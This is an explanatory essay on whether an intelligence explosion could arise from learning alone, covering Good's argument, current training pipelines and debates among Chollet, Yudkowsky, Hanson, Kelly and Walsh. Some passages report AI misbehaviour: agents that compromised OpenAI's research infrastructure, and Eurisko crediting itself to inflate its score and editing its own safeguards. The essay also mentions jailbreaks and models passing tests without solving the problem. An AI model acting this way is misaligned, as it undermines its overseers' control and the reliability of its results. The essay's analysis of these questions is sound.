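# Can a sudden intelligence explosion come from learning alone, without engineered knowledge or human correction?

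## What is claimed, and where does human knowledge enter AI training today?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will cause such an explosion and far surpass human intelligence. The mechanism is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, with or without people involved. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as what drives that process.

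In the strongest form of the hypothesis, people give a general learning system data and computing power, and it then gets better at learning until it rapidly surpasses them, without anyone teaching it a subject or correcting its mistakes. This is a much narrower claim than "AI will become very capable", and one can expect an intelligence explosion without believing it. Judging it requires knowing what people contribute to AI systems today and what else might supply the same thing.

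### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has four steps.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
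3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth holds only if each generation of machines finds improvements that are large enough, and finds them soon enough, to keep the process going. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the machines could improve forever and the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Good did not address this problem, but he did say that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the money would probably buy ultraintelligence.

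Good had made a similar point three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, but getting from there to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

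Good's original argument relies heavily on general learning, but it also relies on people to design, teach and correct machines until the first ultraintelligent one is built, after which the machines take over. He expected that machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor who taught it much as one teaches a child. The designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely take care of that if they chose its parameters correctly. They would find the right parameters by the usual scientific method of successive approximation, trying things and correcting them.

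The word "singularity" has a separate history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in the 1980s and 1990s. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes growth that becomes infinite in a finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. He shows that the first kind is impossible unless the time for one round of the self-improvement loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Everyday usage is looser. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, while describing it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point.

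The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used more broadly now. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. In 2025, Altman applied the term to researchers using AI tools to build better AI, though he called this only a "larval version" (Fortune, 2025). In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. The question is fair, since a model that writes code for the next model has not changed itself.

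In the stricter sense of "recursive", self-improvement must expand the system's capacity to improve, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues trace to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A chess program that plays itself every night does not meet it, because the program gets better at chess but not at making chess programs improve. Most of the excitement about an explosion depends on this stricter kind of self-improvement.

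### What "sudden", "unstructured" and "without people" would mean

Good defined "explosive" in a footnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he pictured medicine making giant strides every month. In the 2025 essay that Fortune covered, Altman described a decade of research being done in a year, or in a month. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's essay, gives the slang terms for this, "fast takeoff" and "FOOM".

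These all describe the speed of progress, whereas a discontinuity is a single step that gains many years' worth of progress at the previous trend. Progress could be explosive without a discontinuity if each week's model were slightly better than the last and weeks brought as much progress as years used to. A single large jump could also be followed by progress at the ordinary rate.

The hypothesis concerns a sudden increase in what AI systems can do, which could happen in a laboratory while hospitals changed only gradually. Anthropic expects that the effects of even fully automated AI development would reach most people at a pace set by other bottlenecks, because no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election.

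Unstructured learning means learning from raw data or experience by a general method, with no hand-built knowledge of the subject. A program that contains a table of chess piece values does not qualify. A network that learns to predict text comes much closer, but the text of the internet includes textbooks, proofs and commented computer code. Although none of this was written for neural networks, it gives them accumulated human knowledge that a network watching a forest through a camera would lack. "Learning alone" can therefore be read leniently, to let the system learn from what people have written, or strictly, to allow only its own experience.

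Ruling out engineered knowledge excludes anything people deliberately put into a system, such as facts, rules, features, the design of practice tasks and tests of success. It still allows general machinery, since a system needs some learning algorithm before it can learn anything.

Ruling out human correction means that nobody finds out what the system gets wrong and then changes its data, rewards, code or design before the next round. Automatic correction, which is most of what a training algorithm does, is still allowed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts improvement loops by who or what validates the improvement. In the first kind, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal validates changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In the third, the closed loop, the system generates, validates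 and applies its own changes with no human review. Only the closed loop meets the condition. Nearly all the work in the survey is of the second kind, though a survey of published papers leaves out most of what AI companies do in private.

### How a leading model of 2026 is made

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "AI is grown more than designed". He means that a model results, to a first approximation, from repeating one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. That is a good description of what the computers do, but people are also involved at every stage.

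In pretraining, the first stage, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The algorithm then calculates how much each of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, contributed to the penalty. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text.

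OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range. A person reading English at 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over 50,000 years to read that much.

The network learns what a verb is, that Paris is in France, and how a loop in a program runs because learning such regularities lowers the training penalty. Nobody programs them in. This part of the process best fits the description "unstructured learning".

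People supply the training text, most of them without knowing it, and people also select it. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included public internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and possibly some user data, and that it cleaned, filtered and deduplicated the mix. Engineers choose the proportions of the data, the size of the network, the settings of the optimiser, and the architecture, which in all current leading models is the Transformer, a human invention. These choices are what Good meant by getting the parameters right. Synthetic data complicates this slightly, because models already learn partly from the output of other models before anyone sets out to build a self-improving one.

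A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To turn it into an assistant, engineers first train it on examples of good answers, with the same penalty as before, and then on preferences. A rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score well.

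People used to do the rating, but AI now usually does it, according to Pachocki, using either a preference model or a document, called a "spec" or "constitution", that sets out how the model should behave. The algorithm itself determines how a finite set of judgements generalizes to conversations nobody foresaw. Pachocki calls the approach effective on average but sometimes brittle, because it depends on how well the training covered the situations that later arise. AI judges save many hours of human work, but humans still contribute the standard behind the judgements.

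Reinforcement learning on tasks is the third stage, and much of the recent gain in reasoning comes from it. The model attempts a problem, perhaps at great length, and a verifier checks whether the result is right. The verifier might be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, or another model with a marking scheme. In a common version, the model might make sixteen attempts at one programming task. If three pass the tests, the algorithm makes the steps in those three more probable. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it finds its own methods, including some its makers would not have thought of, and develops habits such as checking its work or abandoning a bad idea.

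But the model learns nothing from comparing the sixteen attempts if they all fail or all succeed. Someone or something therefore has to keep supplying tasks of the right difficulty, each with a verifier.

That has become an industry. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by a commentator who writes as invertedpassion (2026), puts it at $10 billion and describes a typical product. To teach a model how cross-border leveraged buyouts work, a data company hires someone who does them for a living. The expert designs a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy thousands of such environments. Even if the model discovers how to do the task entirely on its own, the task, the setting and the definition of success are engineered knowledge. They also affect the result. Pachocki notes that current algorithms improve abilities that are easy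 to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify.

Evaluation and repair come last. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on software engineering, scientific reasoning, computer use, and healthcare, among other areas. OpenAI checked that GPT-6 Astra withstood jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) that testers had found in earlier rounds. It also described the changes that made Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to do what people intend, which ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. This is human correction as defined above, because people see a fault in one model and change what goes into the next.

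Sometimes people have to correct a problem immediately rather than in the next model. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened the environments.

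The same document lists the steps that must succeed between one model and the next. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and bad behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into the main run. A failure at any step can delay the whole loop. AI systems now write much of the code involved, but as of September 2026 people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided when to scale up, pause or release.

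### Three routes to an explosion

People could drop out of this process in three quite different ways, and arguments about the singularity often slide from one to another.

The first route is a jump inside a single training run. Engineers start a run with a bigger network or a better training recipe, and during the run the model acquires abilities far beyond those of its predecessors, before anyone can test or repair it. Good's remark about the small extra cost of a baby Newton suggests this kind of jump. So does Pachocki's admission that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, although a surprising result is far from an explosion. This route does not require AI to improve AI. It could produce the ultraintelligent machine with which Good's argument begins, but the self-improvement loop would still have to follow.

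Another possibility is self-training, in which a model learns from outputs or rewards it has produced itself. It writes problems, attempts them, trains on the attempts it rates as good, and repeats the process with slightly better weights. In self-play, a form of self-training, the model competes against copies of itself or sets problems for them. Chen and colleagues describe a "zero-data" variety that starts with only a pretrained model, though it still relies on the data used in pretraining. They also distinguish bounded loops, which improve against a fixed outside standard such as a proof checker, from open-ended loops, which also rewrite their own standard of "better" and have no fixed reference outside themselves.

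The third route is AI systems doing AI research. They would read the last run's results, propose changes, write the code, run the experiments and build a successor that does the same job better. Chen and colleagues describe this improvement as compounding across systems rather than within one. This is the route AI companies are openly pursuing; OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the other two routes, this one still relies on engineered knowledge and correction, because an AI researcher supplies both when it designs tasks, writes tests and fixes faults. An explosion along this route would do without human correction, but it would not come from learning alone, at least in the strict sense.

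The table sets out what would become of each human input if the route worked in its pure form.

| Human input | Jump inside one run | Self-training | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | Still needed | Needed for the starting model, then no more | Already in the models; AI gathers or writes the rest |
| Architecture and learning algorithm | People choose them before the run | People choose them before the first round | AI redesigns them |
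| Tasks and examples | People prepare them before the run | The model writes its own | AI writes them |
| Rewards and verifiers | People prepare them before the run | The model judges itself, or an outside checker remains | AI builds them |
| Tests and repairs between rounds | None, as there is only one round | None by people | AI carries them out |
| Choice of goals | People, before the run | People, at the outset | People at first; AI in a fully closed loop |

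Real systems could combine the routes. An AI research system might find a training recipe that causes a jump during the next training run, or set up a self-training loop that no human researcher had thought to try.

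## Why might progress need accumulated knowledge and correction of mistakes?

On all three routes, people stop contributing and progress gets faster. Sceptics reply that all progress depends on accumulated knowledge and the correction of mistakes, and that people supply both. The argument below combines parts of this case that different writers have defended.

1. What an intelligent system can do depends mainly on accumulated content, such as facts, methods and tools, and much less on the general power of its brain or architecture (François Chollet, Robin Hanson).
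2. Content accumulates through trial and correction. Somebody tries an idea, something exposes its faults, and others build on what survives (Karl Popper, David Deutsch).
3. Exposing a fault takes a test against the world, and thinking harder does not make the world answer sooner (Kevin Kelly).
4. A system that gets better at a task does not thereby get better at improving how it learns (Toby Walsh).
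5. At present, people supply most of the content, choose the tests and improve the learning methods.
6. So a system that had to learn without people would not improve explosively.

The first four premises concern any intelligent system, human or artificial. The fifth is a fair description of how companies made their models in 2026. But the conclusion follows only if machines cannot take over what people do, or can do so only slowly, and most of the dispute is about whether that is true.

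### Does most of our intelligence lie outside the brain?

Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost passage by passage the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet, as Yudkowsky quotes him, sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and no writing. Chollet adds that most people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve the great open problems, and he infers that the environment,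 not the brain, now limits what people achieve. He argues that civilisation as a whole may build superhuman AI, but that a single such AI could not build something more intelligent than itself, just as a single person could not.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that people all have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from their differences about what a very different brain could do. By Chollet's reasoning, one could conclude that humans cannot reach the Moon, since the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets. As for feral children, evolution did not favor brains that could develop without company, because children nearly always had company. The human need for culture is therefore weak evidence of how much culture an artificial learner would need.

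Yudkowsky accepts that a general learner needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but objects to sliding from "some" to "so much that it slows everything down". He is right that the second doesn't follow from the first. The evidence from language models is mixed on whether learners do need that much. Their need for far more text than any person could read fits Chollet's view, but they get through all of it in a single training run, which fits Yudkowsky's.

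Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. If so, there would be no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning the bias from scratch, gives the probability of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as

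(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at one half before any flips, and at 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Another forecaster knows from the start that the coin lands heads 73% of the time. If 200 flips produce 146 heads and both are scored by the −log₂ *p* penalty used in pretraining, the forecaster with built-in knowledge has a total penalty of about 168 bits, and Laplace's rule, starting with no data, has about 172. The built-in knowledge saves about 4 bits here, but it would make the predictions worse if the coin had some other bias.

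A person is more general still. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads each time, while a person soon predicts every flip. None of these learners does well in a world without patterns. The theorem gives such worlds as much weight as any other, but we don't live in one. So in a world like ours, some learners are more general than others, and a general learner can catch up with engineered knowledge if it gets enough data. Data is more expensive in some subjects than in others, since a clinical trial costs far more than a coin flip.

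Chollet's last argument is that science, military empires and personal investments all use past growth to grow further, yet none has grown explosively, because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. He finds that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has not sped up, and blames human bureaucracies, but he thinks a graph of world economic output refutes the general claim that self-improving systems grow linearly.

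The intelligence explosion hypothesis requires growth "at a rapidly accelerating rate", as the philosopher David Thorstad puts it, so steady exponential growth is not enough. Hanson counts at most three episodes in human history in which tools or methods that improved one another substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Such acceleration is therefore rare, though clearly possible.

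### Many small pieces or a few big insights?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a debate that began in 2008 between Yudkowsky and Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to race ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or hours, after perhaps ten important insights into how intelligence works. Hanson thought intelligence, like most technology, consists of many small improvements that no single project could make alone.

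Hanson asks whether anyone should invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people who improve computers. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart predicted much of the future correctly, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

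Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was not tight enough. In a comment on Hanson's posts, he stresses how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. The mouse did not give Engelbart's engineers better brains, whereas an AI that designed a better AI researcher could use it for the next round of research. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the next researcher would find enough to improve.

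Hanson later made the case with a list of fifteen reasons in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the list. Two of the reasons are that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, and that brains are like cities and economies, in which having many capable details matters more than the overall plan. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said his mind could be changed by evidence of big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

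In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a blogger scored the predictions from the two men's debate. Both men were wrong about something large. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, but deep learning went on to need enormous computing power. Hanson had thought it reasonable that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until AI knew enough to learn for itself, but this turned out to be unnecessary. On the value of human content, the blogger contrasted AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, with GPT-4, which learned from a large share of what people have written. The blogger gave Hanson a slight edge overall, though several commenters disputed these judgments.

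Hanson seems to have been right about how much content matters, but to have misjudged how AI systems would acquire it. A general method can absorb content in bulk if someone has already written it down.

Hanson doubts that one project could leave everyone else behind, but he accepts that growth could speed up enormously. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to one of his more recent posts, quotes him as expecting that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may some day double every few months. His argument therefore counts against a lone system that teaches itself, and much less against an explosion spread over many companies that borrow each other's ideas.

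### What cumulative culture implies for machines

In cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones found out and adds to it. Hanson thinks that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that only a modest difference in brains was needed to cross the threshold for sharing it.

Suppose each generation adds five new ideas for every hundred it inherits. If it forgets four, its store of ideas keeps growing by 1% a generation. If it forgets six, the store shrinks by 1% a generation and eventually disappears. A small improvement in memory or teaching can therefore move a population across the threshold from decline to growth, even if individuals become no more inventive.

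This suggests that raw brainpower contributed less to human success than people tend to assume, which counts against premises like Good's. But machines should be exceptionally good at passing on knowledge. A copy of a model keeps everything the original learned, while, as Yudkowsky observes in the MIRI reply, every new human has to start from scratch. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) lists copying among the advantages that might let an AI improve itself, along with quickly editable source code and direct sharing of complex concepts.

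Copying one model is easy, but combining what two models have learned separately is harder. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2008 that two AIs with the same architecture would form different internal concepts and so could not easily trade knowledge. The blogger who scored the debate sided with Hanson on this point, because engineers now reuse parts of one network in another and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* replied that averaging usually requires the networks to share their early training. Engineers can always train one model on another's output, but that is closer to teaching than to copying. Easy sharing would make fast progress more likely, but it would also help competitors, which makes a lone winner less likely.

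There is also a limit to what a learner can get from a fixed body of text. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result. They credit that experiment with catalysing quantum physics. To go further, the learner has to generate new data, as people do when they try things and tell each other what happened.

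*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. Human intelligence has barely changed over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that machines would overtake human techne over a prolonged period rather than in an explosion. The distinction is useful, but the inference is weaker. A language model acquires the written part of human techne all at once, though not the factories and laboratories. And even if machines took decades to overtake everyone, they could still improve very quickly after that.

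### Learning by finding mistakes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation. People guess, try to show the guess is wrong, and keep what survives for the time being. In his view, nobody derives a theory from observations. In a passage from *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that appears in Taking Children Seriously's *Karl Popper on the growth of knowledge*, he distinguishes three senses of "learn" (to discover, to imitate and to make habitual) and says all three work by trial and error.

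Popper thought that amoebas, like people, use trial and error, but an amoeba that relies on a mistaken "theory" about its surroundings dies. People can put a theory into words and criticise it, so we "may succeed in surviving some of our mistaken theories", in a phrase that Taking Children Seriously quotes. On this account, all knowledge grows through correction, and language makes correction less dangerous.

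The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper to argue that AI research has been on the wrong track. He sees knowledge as good explanations, which *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarizes as explanations that are testable and hard to vary without spoiling them. In a 2012 essay, he claimed that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discusses the essay and objects that some kinds of neural network were an important advance. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin reports that Deutsch said in a talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

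A more recent follower applies the argument to language models in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, saying that if exposure to data were enough to produce creativity, there would already be a method for producing Einsteins. This has some force against pretraining alone, but it is out of date for current models. Reinforcement learning against a verifier works by trial and the elimination of error, and models trained this way find methods that nobody showed them. Models can also write down an idea and criticise it before acting on it, which Popper saw as people's advantage over the amoeba. Deutsch could still say that none of this produces deep explanations, but that would be a claim about how good the conjectures are, and it would need testing in each subject.

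The same post uses Popper's argument that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. This rules out predicting what people or machines will discover, but not how fast they will discover it, just as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn.

### Can thinking replace experiment?

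Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers do not contain the answer. Somebody has to do the experiments, which can go only as fast as the biological processes they study. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

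Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, so researchers still have to check against reality whether the omission mattered. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he argues that inventing new kinds of minds will also take experiments, data, and trial and error, so an AI could not design a smarter successor by thinking alone. He still expects AI to speed up science significantly, and he puts the chance of some kind of singularity above zero.

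Kelly is right that AI research is experimental, but its experiments are unusual because they run on computers. Researchers can test ideas on a small neural network, which is a real example of what they study, unlike a biologist's simulation of a cell. They also don't have to wait for biological processes such as metabolism. Kelly's point about omissions still applies in a milder form, because a small network leaves out scale, and a training technique that helps it may not help a network a thousand times larger.

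So how much could faster thinking speed up AI research? In his answer to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might then go 50 times faster. A standard piece of arithmetic shows how much this assumes. If a fraction *s* of the work is waiting for computers, and the rest goes 1,000 times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

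1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000).

For the factor to be 50, *s* has to be about 2%. If waiting takes up 20% of the time, the factor is only 5. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he expects the researchers to switch to smaller and quicker experiments, which would reduce *s*. But his number depends on how far they can do that without losing what they would have learned from the large experiments. Kelly's argument doesn't prove that an explosion is impossible, but it is still a reason to ask how long the necessary experiments take.

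### Is skill at a task the same as skill at improving the learner?

The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, accepts that machines will surpass human intelligence but doubts that a runaway increase in intelligence will follow. One of his main reasons is that people confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. He notes that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people still had to improve deep learning themselves because recognising speech did nothing to improve it. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

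The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if machine learning produced human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to "improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process". Walsh asks why that should be likely, given that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy.

Chalmers, as Yampolskiy summarises him, argues by induction that if one AI can build a slightly better one, and that one can do the same, then enough generations will produce a superintelligence. This depends on the "proportionality thesis" that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. Walsh in effect denies the thesis and adds that the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy replies that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He still calls Walsh's objection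 probably the strongest of those he considers, because nobody yet knew whether a system could improve intelligence in this way.

Yampolskiy's reply is true by definition, so it leaves open whether AI reaches the skills that matter for AI research early or late. Developments since 2016 have weakened Walsh's position on that question. Improving a learning algorithm consists largely of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies. Programming, unlike speech recognition, helps in designing neural networks. Walsh's distinction still holds for a system trained on one narrow subject, and it fits self-training better than it fits AI doing AI research. For example, a model that sets itself harder and harder algebra problems may become very good at algebra without improving the procedure that trains it.

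### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

It is tempting to answer the whole sceptical case by saying that neural networks already correct their own mistakes. Gradient descent, the name for the repeated small adjustments of the weights in training, does little else. With *L* for the penalty and *w* for the weights, each adjustment is

new *w* = old *w* − η × (gradient of *L* at old *w*),

where η is a small step size and the gradient records how strongly each weight affects the penalty. Nobody has to point out the mistakes.

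But the formula takes *L* as given. Following it reduces the error that *L* measures, but cannot reveal that *L* measures the wrong thing. Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss some question repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct answer. A model that predicts the myth with probability 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.9 bits at that point. If a model gives the myth a probability of only 0.01 because it is false, the average penalty is about 4.7 bits. Gradient descent will push the second model towards the first. The network may well learn which kinds of author get the answer right, so the knowledge need not be lost. Even so, pretraining measures error against what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

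A better learning algorithm would not remove this problem, because it would only match the texts more closely. The sceptics are right that learning needs correction and that the standard for correction has to come from somewhere, but that doesn't mean people have to supply it.

Natural selection is one clear case of progress without outside correction, since it produced human intelligence with nobody reviewing the results between generations. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about culture in the MIRI reply, writing that "Human civilization taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since there were no aliens to learn from. Mistakes still had consequences that corrected them, through death in evolution and failed harvests in civilisation. These cases show that progress is possible without outside teachers, but not that it can be fast, because evolution took billions of years and civilisation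 took thousands.

How fast mistakes can be corrected without people depends on what replaces them. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a computer can score millions of games without human help. A proof checker can do the same for formal mathematics. Tests can check a computer program automatically, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong if whoever wrote the tests forgot a case. Chemistry and medicine depend on physical measurements, which are reliable but slow. For an essay or a business strategy, there may be no standard apart from somebody's judgement, and a model used to judge such work applies standards it learned from people.

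Besides a standard of error, a learner needs new opportunities to make mistakes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe two problems for systems that learn by trial and reward. In a small, unchanging world, these systems tend to settle into a routine, generate no new data, and stop learning. In a large world, a complicated action that would earn a reward may be so unlikely to occur by chance that the system never gets a signal to learn from. Designers can reward curiosity, but they still have to decide which direction the system should explore.

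The researchers suggest that other agents could provide new challenges, so that nobody has to design them. Cheetahs and their prey, for example, drive each other to evolve greater speed. Competition of this kind has helped AI systems master several games. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, new situations run out as the players improve. The researchers also judged in 2024 that systems of many agents still failed to build on earlier innovations as human cultures do.

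An AI that does research might do better, because it could notice that a test was too easy or measured the wrong thing and write another, as people do now when they find a model passing tests without solving the problem. But the new test can be faulty too, and the AI needs some way to find out. If it checks each standard only against its own opinion, it may never find a mistake in that opinion. It has to check against something it cannot change to suit itself, such as a measurement or a rule of logic. When the standard concerns what people want, the check has to include people, or at least a record of what they said they wanted.

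## How have hand-built knowledge and learning from scratch each fared?

If what a machine can do depends mainly on what it knows, then how it gets that knowledge matters. People can write the knowledge in by hand, or a general method can learn it from experience. Researchers have pursued both approaches for decades. One of the longest attempts to write knowledge in by hand grew out of a program that its author hoped would make discoveries by itself.

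### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics, for his doctoral thesis in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a ranked list of tasks and applied the relevant heuristics to the top one, which produced examples, new concepts and further tasks.

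AM found the prime numbers by applying a heuristic that treats exceptions as a concept of their own. It had already found that whole numbers can be written as sums of smaller ones, and it had linked addition to multiplication by analogy. The exceptions to this analogy were the numbers that are not the product of two smaller ones.

In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat counted about 200 new concepts from the program. Around 130 were reasonable to explore, including two dozen significant ones, and the other sixty or seventy were "real losers". Nobody guided AM during these runs, but its heuristics came from mathematicians, and Lenat himself had to develop its best ideas. In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna also complained that the program's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance.

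AM eventually ran out of interesting things to do because it could create concepts but not heuristics, and the old heuristics were of little use in the new fields it had opened up. Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to solve this by letting the heuristics work on each other.

At first this failed badly. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute the failure to how the programs represented knowledge. AM stored each mathematical concept as a few lines of the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small random change often gives another meaningful concept. A heuristic could take more than a page of Lisp, and a small change almost always ruined it. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the solution, which took about six years to find. He split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts, and as the average part shrank from 60 lines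 to 3, small changes began to produce meaningful heuristics.

Eurisko could rewrite its own rules. In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions marked it as relevant far more often, but it never actually was, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and kept the one that forbade this kind of replacement, along with a variant of another.

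Eurisko also went wrong in ways that are familiar today. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard, Lenat finally had to put a small part of the code where they could not edit it. Eurisko's edits to the code that controlled its own operation always produced bugs.

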